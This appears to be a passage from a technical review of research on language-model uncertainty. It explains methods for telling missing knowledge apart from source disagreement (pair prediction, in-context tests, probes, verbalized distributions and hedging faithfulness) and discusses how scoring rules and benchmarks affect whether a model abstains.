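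*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to separate missing knowledge from disagreement among sources by changing the training data. Each training example contains a question and two answers drawn independently from the real distribution of answers. The model predicts the first answer, then predicts the second after seeing the first. If it has already learned that documents split evenly between 1912 and 1913, seeing one document's answer doesn't change its prediction for the next. If it has learned only that all the documents give the same year, it can predict the next answer once it has seen one.

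The mathematics is short. Let $\theta$ be the share of documents about a particular bridge that give 1912. Two independently drawn documents both give 1912 with probability $\theta^2$. The model doesn't have $\theta$ itself. What it has learned may fit many bridges with different values of $\theta$, and if the model is calibrated, its predictions are averages over those bridges:

$$p(y) = \mathbb{E}[\theta], \qquad p(y,y) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2],$$

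where $y$ is the answer "1912" and $p(y,y)$ is the probability that both answers are 1912. Subtracting the square of the first from the second gives

$$p(y,y) - p(y)^2 = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] - \mathbb{E}[\theta]^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

This is the variance of the true share, given what the model has learned. It is zero if the model has identified the share exactly, whatever that share is. The rest of the variance in a single answer, $\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]$, comes from disagreement among the documents. The table shows three situations in which the model gives 1912 a probability of 0.5.

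| What the model has learned | Probability that both answers are 1912 | Variance from missing knowledge | Variance from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The documents are split 50:50 | 0.25 | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 | 0.25 |
| They are split 70:30, but the majority could be for either year | (0.49 + 0.09)/2 = 0.29 | 0.29 − 0.25 = 0.04 | 0.21 |
| They all agree, but on either year | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 0 |

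The entropy of a single answer is 0.693 nats in every row. The middle row shows that the two kinds of uncertainty can occur together and that the method measures the amount of each.

Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated on pairs if and only if it gives the correct value of this variance along with its ordinary probabilities. They also convert the variance into an error margin. If the variance is 0.0001, for example, the true share lies within about 4.5 percentage points of the model's probability for at least 95% of such questions.

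For long answers, a ratio is more convenient:

$$C = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid y)}.$$

The denominator of $C$ is the model's probability of giving answer $y$ again after seeing it once. For the known split, $C$ is 0.5/0.5 = 1, and for the forgotten year it is 0.5/1 = 0.5. If the model is calibrated, the chance that it gives an answer the real distribution never produces is at most $1 - C$. The forgotten year reaches this limit because half of the model's answers would be a year that appears in no document.

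### Photographs, digits of π and a frozen lake

Johnson and colleagues first tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. People disagreed about ambiguous images, so the researchers could compare a classifier's estimates with the share of people who chose each label. They also tested an ensemble of eight separately trained classifiers, because disagreement between such classifiers is a common measure of missing knowledge. The table gives each method's prediction of its own squared error and its actual squared error.

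| Method and task | Predicted error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| Best pair-trained classifier, original images | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Ensemble, original images | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| Best pair-trained classifier, harder images | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble, harder images | 0.014 | 0.148 |

The harder images had scrambled centres and came from more categories. The ensemble's error nearly tripled on them, but its members agreed with one another as much as they did on the easier ones. Classifiers with the same design and training data can all miss the same pattern, so their agreement isn't good evidence that they have learned the right shares.

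To test this on text, the researchers trained a small language model to make true statements about individual digits of π, such as that a digit is even or that its name has three letters. As in open-ended writing, several different replies could be correct. Early digits appeared more often in the training data than later ones, and the model hadn't learned digit 2,506. When it was shown "That's spelled S E V E N" as a first answer for that digit, the probability it gave the same statement as a second answer was more than ten times the original probability. $C$, the ratio of the original probability to the new one, was therefore only 0.09. Filtering replies by $C$ kept more replies, with fewer falsehoods among them, than filtering by probability or by the size of groups of replies with the same meaning.

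A final experiment used a game in which players cross a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The model learned from experts who always knew where the patch was, but it could see the patch only half the time. If it had simply imitated the experts, it would have crossed at random when the patch was hidden, much as a base model guesses birthdays because it imitates people who know them. With the ratio as a filter, the model took only paths that were safe wherever the patch was.

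The method has weaknesses for chatbots. The language model in the π experiment had only 19 million parameters, and even there $C$ sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. In rare cases $C$ reached about 10,000, usually because the first answer was malformed. Post-training often damages calibration, so it could make these errors worse.

The method also needs two independent answers to every training question. A fact that the corpus states only once, as in case C, has no second answer to pair with the first. For better-documented bridges, developers could pair documents on the same subject, but two articles from the same newspaper group would agree more often than independent ones. The model would learn to predict that agreement, and the calculation would then classify a dispute as missing knowledge. Johnson and colleagues think it would be practical to collect pairs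 for fine-tuning, though they haven't tried this with a large model.

### Repeating an answer in the prompt

Researchers can approximate pair prediction without new training. In pretraining, a model often processes several unrelated documents in a row, with a special marker between them. Researchers can therefore put one of the model's own answers in the prompt as if it came from an earlier document, then measure how much the model's prediction changes. This method is called iterative prompting.

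Ahdritz and colleagues call their version the In-Context Learning Test. They illustrate it with the unfinished sentence "Vänern is the largest lake in", which a model might continue with "Sweden" with 40% probability, "Norway" with 40%, and "Europe" with 20%.

1. The researcher completes the sentence with each of the three candidates.
2. Each completed sentence goes into a new prompt, followed by the marker for a new document and the original unfinished sentence.
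3. The model predicts the next word again. After the sentence about Sweden, it might give Sweden 90% and the other two 5% each. After the one about Norway, it might give Norway 90%.
4. The researcher calculates the entropy of each new prediction and keeps the lowest.

In this example, the entropy falls from 1.05 nats to 0.39. A large fall suggests missing knowledge, because the model adopts an answer that its training gave it no firm basis to reject. By contrast, after "Sweden has beautiful landscapes", a model can still complete a second "Sweden has beautiful" with "lakes", since both sentences can be true. The test doesn't identify the right answer, because the false sentence about Norway shifts the model's output as much as the true one about Sweden.

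To check that a language model can learn this behaviour, Ahdritz and colleagues trained one with about 100 million parameters on artificial yes-or-no questions. Some questions had a fixed answer, and others had a new random answer each time. At first, the model gave yes and no nearly equal probability on both kinds. After seeing an answer in the prompt, it adopted that answer for the fixed questions but stayed near 50:50 for the random ones. However, the first digit of each question indicated which kind it was, and real questions have no such label.

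On real text, the test worked only moderately well. The researchers applied it to words in Wikipedia articles about which Meta's LLaMA 7B was unsure, and used a larger LLaMA model to judge whether the uncertainty came from missing knowledge. The test's AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the model's ordinary entropy. For LLaMA 30B it was 0.61. Without a marker between the two copies of the sentence, the AUROC dropped to 0.56.

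The test failed on the Pythia models, with AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.54. Ahdritz and colleagues report that these models seem to repeat information from the prompt whatever the question. This seriously limits the test, which measures missing knowledge only if a model copies selectively. A chatbot that had learned to rely on its prompt might repeat 1912 for both bridges.

The experiment by Marjanović and colleagues provides some indirect evidence about disputed facts. Llama 2 adopted a passage's answer less often for disputed facts than for settled facts, most of which it didn't know. The test would predict this, but other differences between the two sets of questions could also explain it.

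### Learning from a larger model

Ahdritz and colleagues also trained classifiers, called probes, to detect missing knowledge from a model's activations. Probes need labelled examples, and nobody has a list of what a model hasn't learned, so the researchers used a larger model from the same family as a substitute. If the small model's prediction of the next token was uncertain and the large model's was almost certain, they labelled the small model's uncertainty as missing knowledge. If both predictions were uncertain, they treated the uncertainty as a property of the text.

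One example is a passage about the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and his doctoral supervisor, Max Born. When predicting Born's first name, the small model divided its probability among Max, Arnold and Albert, while the large model was much more certain. Most of the tokens on which the two models differed strongly were names, dates or technical terms.

A probe could exploit two shortcuts. Small and large models tend to have high entropy at the same points in a text, and the token that follows certain others, such as a full stop, is nearly always hard to predict. The researchers therefore compared only tokens on which the small model's entropy was in a narrow range, and balanced the examples so that the probe couldn't infer the answer from the preceding token. They used Wikipedia articles written after the LLaMA models' training data ended, so the large model couldn't have memorized them.

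| Small and large model | Text in the test | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | Wikipedia | 0.94 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | Wikipedia | 0.93 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | Wikipedia | 0.87 |
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | Questions and answers from Stack Exchange | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | Computer code | 0.82 |
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 |

With the LLaMA models, the best possible threshold on the small model's entropy reached only 0.54 on Wikipedia. All the probes in the table were linear and were trained only on Wikipedia, so their success on other kinds of text suggests that they detect something more general than patterns specific to encyclopaedia writing.

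These figures come from an easier task than a chatbot would face. The researchers left out tokens on which the large model was moderately sure, and including those tokens lowered accuracy from above 85% to about 75%. They also made the two classes equally common. On realistic text, the probes still fail to detect too many cases of missing knowledge to be practical.

A more basic problem with the labels is that the large model's knowledge is also incomplete. When neither model has learned a fact, the method labels the uncertainty as a property of the text. It would give this label to the birthday in an obscure obituary, although the uncertainty there clearly comes from missing knowledge. A larger reference model would reduce the problem but probably not remove it, because knowledge of rare facts improves slowly with model size.

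The probes also might not recognize a dispute. In ordinary text, most of a large model's remaining uncertainty comes from open-ended sentences, so a probe could do well just by recognizing whether a sentence calls for one particular word. "The bridge opened in" calls for one particular year whether or not the sources agree, so such a probe might classify both bridges as cases of missing knowledge. The same objection applies to the In-Context Learning Test.

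More recent probes predict errors without distinguishing their causes. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's activations change from layer to layer, for example whether one layer's contribution opposes what earlier layers built up. A linear probe used these measurements and the answer's probability to predict mistakes on four-option questions. It ranked answers better than the probability alone in 41 of 45 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3.3 70B on a summarization test, the error rate averaged over all abstention thresholds fell from about 30% to 10%.

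Eusebi and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions to remove the spread that comes from several valid answers. This makes their results easier to interpret but excludes cases like the bridge whose date is disputed. An answer key with one correct year marks a documented alternative and an invented one as equally wrong, so a probe trained on it would get no signal for telling them apart.

### Uncertain about the texts or about the world

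Some researchers doubt that missing knowledge and disagreement among sources can be cleanly separated. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) lists conflicting annotations as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, which more data cannot reduce, but acknowledges that this is difficult to separate fully from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. If sources disagree about when a bridge opened, the disagreement is a property of the texts, but it is also a lack of knowledge for someone who wants to know the date.

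The calculation with pairs shows where this ambiguity comes from. In case B, with an even split, a model that has learned the split has no missing knowledge about what the next document will say, so the variance is 0. Now suppose that both answers in each training pair come from town archives, which we assume never contradict one another. The true share $\theta$ for 1912 is then either 1 or 0. If the model still gives each year 50%, the variance is 0.25, and all the uncertainty is missing knowledge. The two calculations use the same model probabilities and differ only in what the model is predicting.

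A variance of 0 therefore means that a chatbot trained on documents has learned what they say, even if they all repeat the guidebook's misprint.

Different definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can classify the same dispute in opposite ways. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two ways of dividing a model's total entropy. The first holds the model's parameters fixed, measures the entropy that remains, and averages it over plausible parameter settings. If every setting splits 50:50 between two answers, the remaining 0.693 nats count as aleatoric. The second holds the interpretation of the question fixed and measures the entropy that remains, for example by asking separately when carts first crossed the bridge and when the mayor cut the ribbon. If the model still splits 50:50 on each question, the remaining 0.693 nats count as epistemic.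 A real dispute about one event leaves the full 0.693 nats in both calculations, so the first method classifies it as aleatoric and the second as epistemic.

*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that different phrasings of the same answer also add spread. If a model puts all its probability on 1912 but divides it equally among four wordings, the entropy over exact wordings is 1.386 nats, twice that of the disputed bridge. Grouping answers by meaning should reduce this to 0, if the grouping model matches "two years before the war" with 1912. The ratio $C$ accounts for wording without any grouping. If the phrasing of one document doesn't help the model predict the phrasing of the next, each wording has a probability of 25% both before and after the model processes it, and $C$ is 1.

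Goloburda and colleagues sort uncertainty by what a system should do about it. The system should abstain or search when it lacks knowledge, ask the user what they mean when a question is ambiguous, and give any one of the right answers when there are several. They point out that these categories don't match the traditional two, since a user can remove an ambiguity by clarifying the question, and a variety of right answers isn't noise. A documented dispute would need a further category, because the system should report more than one answer without implying that all of them are true.

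The most direct test would compare facts on which the training sources disagree with facts that a model has partly forgotten, matched so that the model gives the same probabilities for both. The experiments with photographs, digits of π and Wikipedia text didn't make this comparison. Pham and colleagues' models would be a good starting point, since their training data contained contradictory biographies for only half of the invented people.

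## Whether a model can say in words what its training data contained

A base model that has learned case B perfectly gives 1912 in about 70% of its answers and 1913 in the rest, but a user who asks once gets only one year, with no sign of uncertainty. A model can have this distribution without being able to report it, for example by telling the user that "most sources say 1912, some say 1913".

The 1,000 documents train the model to predict which year follows "the bridge opened in". The probability that it writes "sources differ" depends on other texts, in which somebody compared sources. If nobody has compared sources for this bridge, no document gives the proportions, and nothing in training directly rewards the model for stating them correctly. A local historian's remark that "a few books give 1913" would help, but the model could repeat it without any record of how many books there are.

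### Coins whose bias no document states

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether a model trained only on single outcomes can describe their proportion. They invented four coins with names such as KLS and wrote short computer programs that each flip one coin once and print the result. Two coins were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The bias was 70:30 in half of the training runs and 80:20 in the rest. The researchers fine-tuned 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and 8 copies of GPT-4, each on 1,500 flips per coin. No training example contained a probability, and each coin's bias varied between runs, so its name alone did not indicate its bias.

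They then asked the models about the coins.

| Question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Which side is more likely, or which bet is better? | Above the baseline on most versions | Very good |
| Is the coin biased or fair? | Failed | Very good |
| What exactly is the bias? | Poor, but above the baseline | Poor, but above the baseline |

One version of the last question was whether a coin was more likely to have landed heads 70 times in 100 or 80 times. Every model favored 80, whatever its training data, so a user with only one of these models could not have told from its answer which coin it had been trained on. But models trained on 80:20 coins favored 80 more strongly, and by comparing models the researchers could tell which bias 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 copies and all 8 GPT-4 copies had been trained on. Telling 70:30 from 80:20 with 90% reliability takes at least 122 flips, so the models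 must have combined evidence from many separate examples.

The models had also learned the wrong proportions. After training on 70:30 coins, they gave the more common side a probability of about 0.82, and after 80:20 coins, about 0.97, although the training loss is lowest at the true values. Treutlein and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that GPT's earlier post-training or some undisclosed feature of OpenAI's fine-tuning service might be responsible. With the same distortion, a model trained on case B's 70:30 split would give 82:18.

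Both learned values are closer to 80 than to 70, so a model that accurately reported its own probabilities would have chosen 80 every time on the question about 70 and 80. The researchers therefore rescored the answers against the learned values. The multiple-choice results didn't change. On a test that asked for a program with the coin's probability written into it, GPT-4's score rose and GPT-3.5's fell. The experiment leaves open whether the models were bad at describing their own probabilities or had learned the wrong ones.

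Another of the five tasks resembles a dispute more closely. Each training document showed three pairs of numbers that followed one of two rules, for example "subtract 1" or "multiply by 3", without naming the rules or mentioning that there were two. The models learned to continue such documents almost perfectly. When Treutlein and colleagues asked them to pick the two rules out of five, the models did better than the baseline but still badly, so they had learned the distribution but mostly could not report it.

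When GPT-3.5 was given up to 200 examples in its prompt instead of being trained on them, and had to answer without writing out any reasoning, it did no better than the baseline on the coins. Treutlein and colleagues take this as a sign that the fine-tuned models weren't recalling individual flips and counting them as they answered. More likely, training had already combined the flips into something the model could use. If so, a chatbot wouldn't need to recall 700 documents one by one to say that most of them give 1912.

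The coin result comes from two old OpenAI models that outsiders can't inspect. Treutlein and colleagues repeated one task on an open model, Llama 3, with similar results, but in that task the model infers hidden ones and zeros from sums, so it doesn't test proportions. They also trained the models on narrow datasets built for the purpose. In pretraining, the documents about one bridge are scattered among billions of others, which could make the proportions harder to learn, although the researchers think the greater variety of pretraining text might help.

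### Asking for several answers with probabilities

A simpler approach is to ask an existing chatbot for the distribution. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) replaced requests such as "tell me a joke about coffee" with requests for five jokes and the probability of each. They mainly wanted more varied answers, but their explanation of why the method works is also relevant to the bridge.

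They argue that a chatbot gives the same answer again and again partly because the people who rate answers in post-training prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, raters tended to find the answer that a base model considered more probable more helpful. If the reward includes a bonus for familiarity with weight $\alpha$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for departing from the base model, then among equally good answers the best model gives each one a probability proportional to

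$$\hat p(\text{answer})^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

With $\gamma = 3$, a 70:30 split becomes about 93:7. On this account, a model asked for a list with probabilities also gives the most familiar kind of reply, but that reply is itself a distribution and can resemble the one the base model learned. The argument shows that this could happen but doesn't establish where the numbers in the reply come from.

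Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give a probability for each. They averaged the probabilities over ten attempts and compared them with how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public training corpus. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions was 0.12. When asked for one state at a time, the model mostly named a few, such as California and Texas.

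This is encouraging, but it is a single question, and RedPajama is only a stand-in for Claude's training data, which Anthropic doesn't publish. A divergence of 0.12 can also be large enough to reverse the majority. With natural logarithms and only two possible answers, it is about the distance between 70:30 and 46:54.

In a larger test, Zhang and colleagues used 40 questions of this kind, each with at least 20 right answers. They collected 100 answers per question and compared each answer's frequency in that sample with its frequency in RedPajama, ignoring the stated probabilities. The results are averages over the models they tested.

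| Request | Divergence from the corpus | Share of right answers that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 14.43 | 10% |
| A list of 20 | 4.27 | 64% |
| A list of 20 with probabilities | 3.50 | 67% |
| The same, over several turns | 3.22 | 71% |

Most of the improvement came from asking for a list, and adding probabilities helped a little more. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. Model size probably matters too. *Sample What You Say* (2026) tried the published prompt with 100 target distributions on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For 46 of the targets, every stated probability was zero, and for another 14, the list contained only answers that the target ruled out.

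Listing states is also an easier case than dating a bridge, because fifty answers are correct. On 300 SimpleQA questions, which have one right answer each, Zhang and colleagues compared five separate attempts with a list of five answers and their probabilities. The right answer appeared at least once for 43.0% of questions with separate attempts and 44.8% with the list. A chatbot told to list five opening years will give five, even in case A, where every document agrees. The probabilities would then need to be good enough to show that four of the years were invented, and the SimpleQA test didn't check for that.

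### Describing a population and imitating its members

Surveys provide a better check on stated percentages, because the true distribution is available. Researchers who use chatbots in place of survey respondents usually give the model a persona, such as a retired teacher with a certain income and party, ask for that person's answer, and repeat this for many personas. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* compared this method with asking GPT-4o what percentage of Americans would choose each option, using 100 five-option questions from Pew Research Center surveys.

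The researchers compared distributions using total variation distance, the share of responses that would have to move to a different option for two distributions to match. The distance from Pew's results was 0.46 with 100 personas per question and 0.22 with one direct question about the population. The direct question was still closer to Pew's results when the researchers chose personas to match the actual respondents. The personas did worse partly because they were too predictable. When the researchers asked the same persona the same question 50 times, it gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases.

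The same paper reports that GPT-4o could describe artificial distributions to within 0.03, but the prompt had already given those distributions, so the model only had to repeat them. The survey results are more informative, and *BehaviorBench* (2026) supports them. Across nine tasks comparing models with human behaviour, distributions that models stated outright tended to be more accurate than those they produced by imitating one person at a time.

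These findings suggest how a post-trained chatbot could report a dispute even if it gives the same answer every time. Post-training narrows the range of replies to a question, but a single reply can list several answers and how common each one is. A chatbot that answers "1912" 100 times out of 100 might still reply, when asked how sources differ, that most give 1912 and some give 1913.

The surveys don't show that it would, though. Pew measured the opinions of a population, which can differ a lot from those in a corpus, where a small number of people write most of the text. A model that had counted its training documents perfectly might therefore do worse on this test than one that had learned about Americans from demographic reports. Pew also publishes its results, so GPT-4o may have learned some of the percentages directly. A distance of 0.22 still puts more than a fifth of the respondents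 under the wrong option.

### Hedging words and percentages

Chatbots more often express uncertainty about a single answer, with words such as "probably" or a percentage. Whether these expressions match anything inside the model is a separate question from whether the answers are right. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) call a reply faithful if it sounds as confident as is warranted by the consistency of the model's answers when asked the same question repeatedly.

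To measure this, they split each reply into assertions. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rates how decisively the reply makes each assertion, from 0 to 1. It then checks the assertion against 20 further replies to the same question, and the share that support it is the model's confidence. (A reply that neither supports nor contradicts the assertion counts as half.) The score for a reply with $N$ assertions is

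$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\,\text{decisiveness}_n - \text{confidence}_n\right|.$$

If a chatbot states flatly that the bridge opened in 1912, with a decisiveness of 1, and 14 of the 20 further replies agree, its score is 0.7. If it instead writes "probably 1912" and the judge rates that at 0.7, its score is 1, even if the bridge opened in 1913. The judge is only a rough substitute for human readers, since its ratings correlated with theirs at about 0.67.

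Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on 10 datasets and concluded that the models largely fail to hedge faithfully. Telling the models to express uncertainty helped only slightly. Techniques meant to make stated confidence match accuracy could make it less faithful, which can happen because a model's answers may be consistent but wrong. The most effective method was a system prompt that told the model to reflect on its confidence before answering and to express its doubts in the answer. Another language model wrote these prompts, and the same prompt could be used for every dataset. The prompts improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the new replies to the originals 83% of the time.

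However, a faithful reply can still hide that a fact is disputed. A post-trained chatbot that answers "1912" in all 20 further replies has a confidence of 1 by this measure, so it gets a perfect score for stating 1912 without a hedge, even though 300 documents disagree. Liu and colleagues' use of beam search to generate the further replies adds to the problem. Beam search looks for the most probable wordings instead of drawing at random, so the share of replies that give 1912 may not equal the model's probability for that year.

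Words for uncertainty are also imprecise. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews how people express doubt. In the studies it covers, people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%, so the word could describe either 1912 or 1913 in case B. People also hedge for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as politeness to a superior or fear of blame. They often round percentages to a multiple of five, which can signal that they don't know the exact number.

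Language models learn these habits from text. Ulmer and colleagues found that how often hedges appear in a corpus depends heavily on the kind of writing, and that the hedges of five commercial chatbots also varied with the subject and the preceding conversation. The chatbots' calibration errors reached 44%. In some cases, words that strengthen or weaken a claim perfectly matched whether the answer was right, and in others the relationship was reversed. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which stated percentages clustered in a few narrow ranges. These results are what one would expect if "I'm 90% sure" were partly a phrase that people use in that sort of conversation, and only partly a report of the model's own uncertainty. The small Chinese, English and Japanese base models are also consistent with this explanation, since their hedging followed the style of their training texts.

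Even an accurate "70% sure" could describe either case B or a half-remembered case C. To tell the user which, the chatbot has to say something about its sources.

### Memory or general knowledge

Suppose a chatbot correctly says that its training data mention California more often than Wyoming. It may have some access to a trace that training left behind, which would be a form of introspection. Or it may reason, as someone who had never seen the corpus could, that more people write about California because far more people live there.

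General knowledge could explain much of the evidence above. The populations of US states would probably give a fair estimate of how often text mentions each one. GPT-4o's percentages for survey questions could come from what it has learned about American politics. When Zhang and colleagues asked for dice rolls together with their probabilities, the results were spread almost evenly over the six faces, which a model can achieve without remembering any recorded rolls. A chatbot could also hedge faithfully by learning to hedge whenever a question looks obscure, because its answers vary on those questions.

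The most direct test would be to ask a model how often a name or fact occurs in its training data and compare its answer with the real count. Such published tests are hard to find, even though public corpora make the counting possible. Merullo and colleagues estimated these counts from measurements of a model's internals but did not ask the model for them.

A model could also easily pass such a test for the wrong reason. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the corpus of OLMo 2. On logarithmic scales, the counts correlated with the countries' areas at 0.62. The paper notes that a model could use the number of mentions to predict which of two countries is larger. Conversely, a model that has learned the areas could use them to account for about 38% of the variation in the counts without having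 memorized the counts. It could probably account for more by also using population and wealth.

A good test therefore needs names for which general knowledge gives the wrong answer. There should be plenty, since *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.29 between how often names appear in Dolma, a public training corpus, and how often they appear in Wikidata. Some of the mismatch may come from names that several people or places share, but researchers could check for that. They could then choose pairs of names that are equally prominent in Wikidata and have equally popular Wikipedia pages, but differ tenfold in how often they appear in the corpus, and ask a model which name appeared more often in its training data.

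Comparing two models trained on different corpora would make the test stricter. If each model's replies matched its own corpus better than the other's, shared knowledge of the world couldn't be the reason. An even stricter test would train two copies of a model on corpora that differ only in how many documents state certain invented facts. The researchers would assign these document counts at random and leave out any text that mentions the counts. Any difference between the two copies' estimates would then have to come from the difference in their training documents.

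The coin experiment already has the most important part of this design. The coins were invented and their biases changed from run to run, so general knowledge could not have revealed which side KLS favoured. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the list of US states, although the states came from a newer model and the comparison used real text. It also shows that training on single outcomes can affect a model's statements about their proportions.

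The experiment doesn't show that the models examined their own probabilities when they answered. Training on thousands of flips may have separately made "H" more likely in a program and "KLS usually lands heads" more likely in prose. Researchers could test this by altering a fine-tuned model's internal activity so that it predicts tails for KLS, then asking it which side the coin favours. If its description changed too, the description would depend on the same information as the predictions; otherwise, the two would depend on different effects of the same training.

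Prior knowledge can also distort a report that starts from the training data. In another task from *Connecting the Dots*, models learned only the distances and directions between other cities and one identified by a code number, then had to name that city. GPT-3.5 was right 56% of the time when the city was Paris, Tokyo or another very famous place. But when it was Ankara, the models named Istanbul, even after training on Ankara's distances from other Turkish cities. Istanbul's fame outweighed the evidence from those distances. A chatbot asked what most sources say about the bridge could make the same mistake by naming the year that best fits what it has learned about bridges of the period.

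For famous subjects, an estimate from general knowledge may be good enough, and a user would lose little if the chatbot had no access to its own memory. Such an estimate is much less useful for a particular bridge, because a chatbot can't infer from general knowledge of bridges that 300 documents give 1913 as this one's opening date. General knowledge might suggest only that opening dates are often disputed, and on that basis a chatbot could write "sources differ" about any bridge.

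So the bridges in cases A and B would make a useful test. Researchers could invent many bridges of each kind, keep the number of documents the same, and ask a model trained on those documents whether its sources agree. A model that relied on general knowledge would report disputes equally often for both kinds, while one that could report what its training data contained would report them mostly for case B.

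## Turning the signals into an answer, a hedge, alternatives or an admission of ignorance

Even a chatbot with a perfect record of its training documents would need a rule for deciding what to write. It could answer plainly, hedge, give more than one possible answer or say that it doesn't know. The best choice depends partly on how much harm a wrong answer would do compared with no answer.

### How sure a model should be before it answers

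Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ earns on average

$$p - (1-p)L.$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. If we call that threshold $t$, the penalty that produces it is

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the second penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at about 67%.) With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making.

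Giving partial credit for blank answers has the same effect as penalizing wrong ones. If a blank answer earns 75% of the credit and a wrong one earns nothing, a student should answer only when more than 75% sure. C. K. Chow analysed this kind of trade-off in 1970, and some national exams have built it into their scoring, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

The table applies the rule to the bridges. It assumes that the model's best guess has a 99% chance of being right in case A, 70% in cases B and C, and 5% in case D, where the model can only choose among about twenty plausible years. Each entry is the average score for answering "1912", or for giving the best guess in case D.

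| Case | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sources agree | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| B, sources disagree | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| C, half-remembered | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| D, no source | 0.05 | −0.90 | −2.80 | −8.50 |

The rule works well in cases A and D at every penalty above zero. At a penalty of 3, it makes the model write "I don't know" in case B, even though the model could give two well-documented dates.

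The probability in this rule is the chance that the answer is true, which can differ from the share of texts that state it. If every document in case A copies the misprinted guidebook, a model that is 99% confident in the misprint will answer at all four penalties and lose points whenever the penalty is above zero.

### Why one confidence figure isn't enough

The rule is more useful when it covers every statement a chatbot could make. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model should give the most useful response in which it is at least $t$ confident, and call this behavioural calibration. A vaguer statement is less useful but more likely to be true. Here are some invented but plausible probabilities for three replies about the bridge.

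| Reply | Probability that it is true in case B | Probability that it is true in case C |
|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1912." | 70% | 70% |
| "It opened in 1912 or 1913." | 98% | 98% |
| "Sources disagree about the year." | 95% | 2% |

At a threshold of 90%, the first reply fails in both cases and the second passes in both. Only the third reply distinguishes the two cases, and its probability depends on why the model is uncertain, which can't be determined from the probabilities of the two years.

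"Probably 1912" is an honest hedge in either case, as long as "probably" matches the model's confidence. To tell the user about the dispute as well, a chatbot needs a second measurement, such as the one Johnson and colleagues obtained by training models on pairs of answers.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks measure the share of right answers, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". Suppose two models are each asked for 1,000 birthdays that neither has learned. One guesses a date every time and gets about three right and 997 wrong. The other answers "I don't know" every time, so it makes no false statements but has the lower accuracy.

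In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a 1 to 10 scale, and its instructions suggest that an abstention could score lower than a fair reply containing a falsehood.

A separate benchmark for hallucinations does little to change the incentive to guess, because the other benchmarks outnumber it. Web search doesn't remove the incentive either, since a model whose search finds nothing can still score points only by guessing.

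To show the effect on a developer's choices, Kalai and colleagues added a simple check to four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The system gave the first answer if they were and abstained if they weren't. The average scores in their 2026 article imply these percentages of right, wrong and missing answers, to within a point or two.

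| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it also withheld some right answers, so all four models lost accuracy. A developer who cared only about accuracy would leave the check out. But with a penalty of 1, all four scores rose, with GPT-5's going from 0.05 to 0.28.

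This shows what accuracy scores reward, but not how much they have influenced developers' decisions. Claude Opus 4.5 left a third of the questions unanswered even without the check, so its developers evidently accepted some loss of accuracy. The table is also a poor guide to which developer's model is best, because the researchers used each model's default settings and did not equalize costs.

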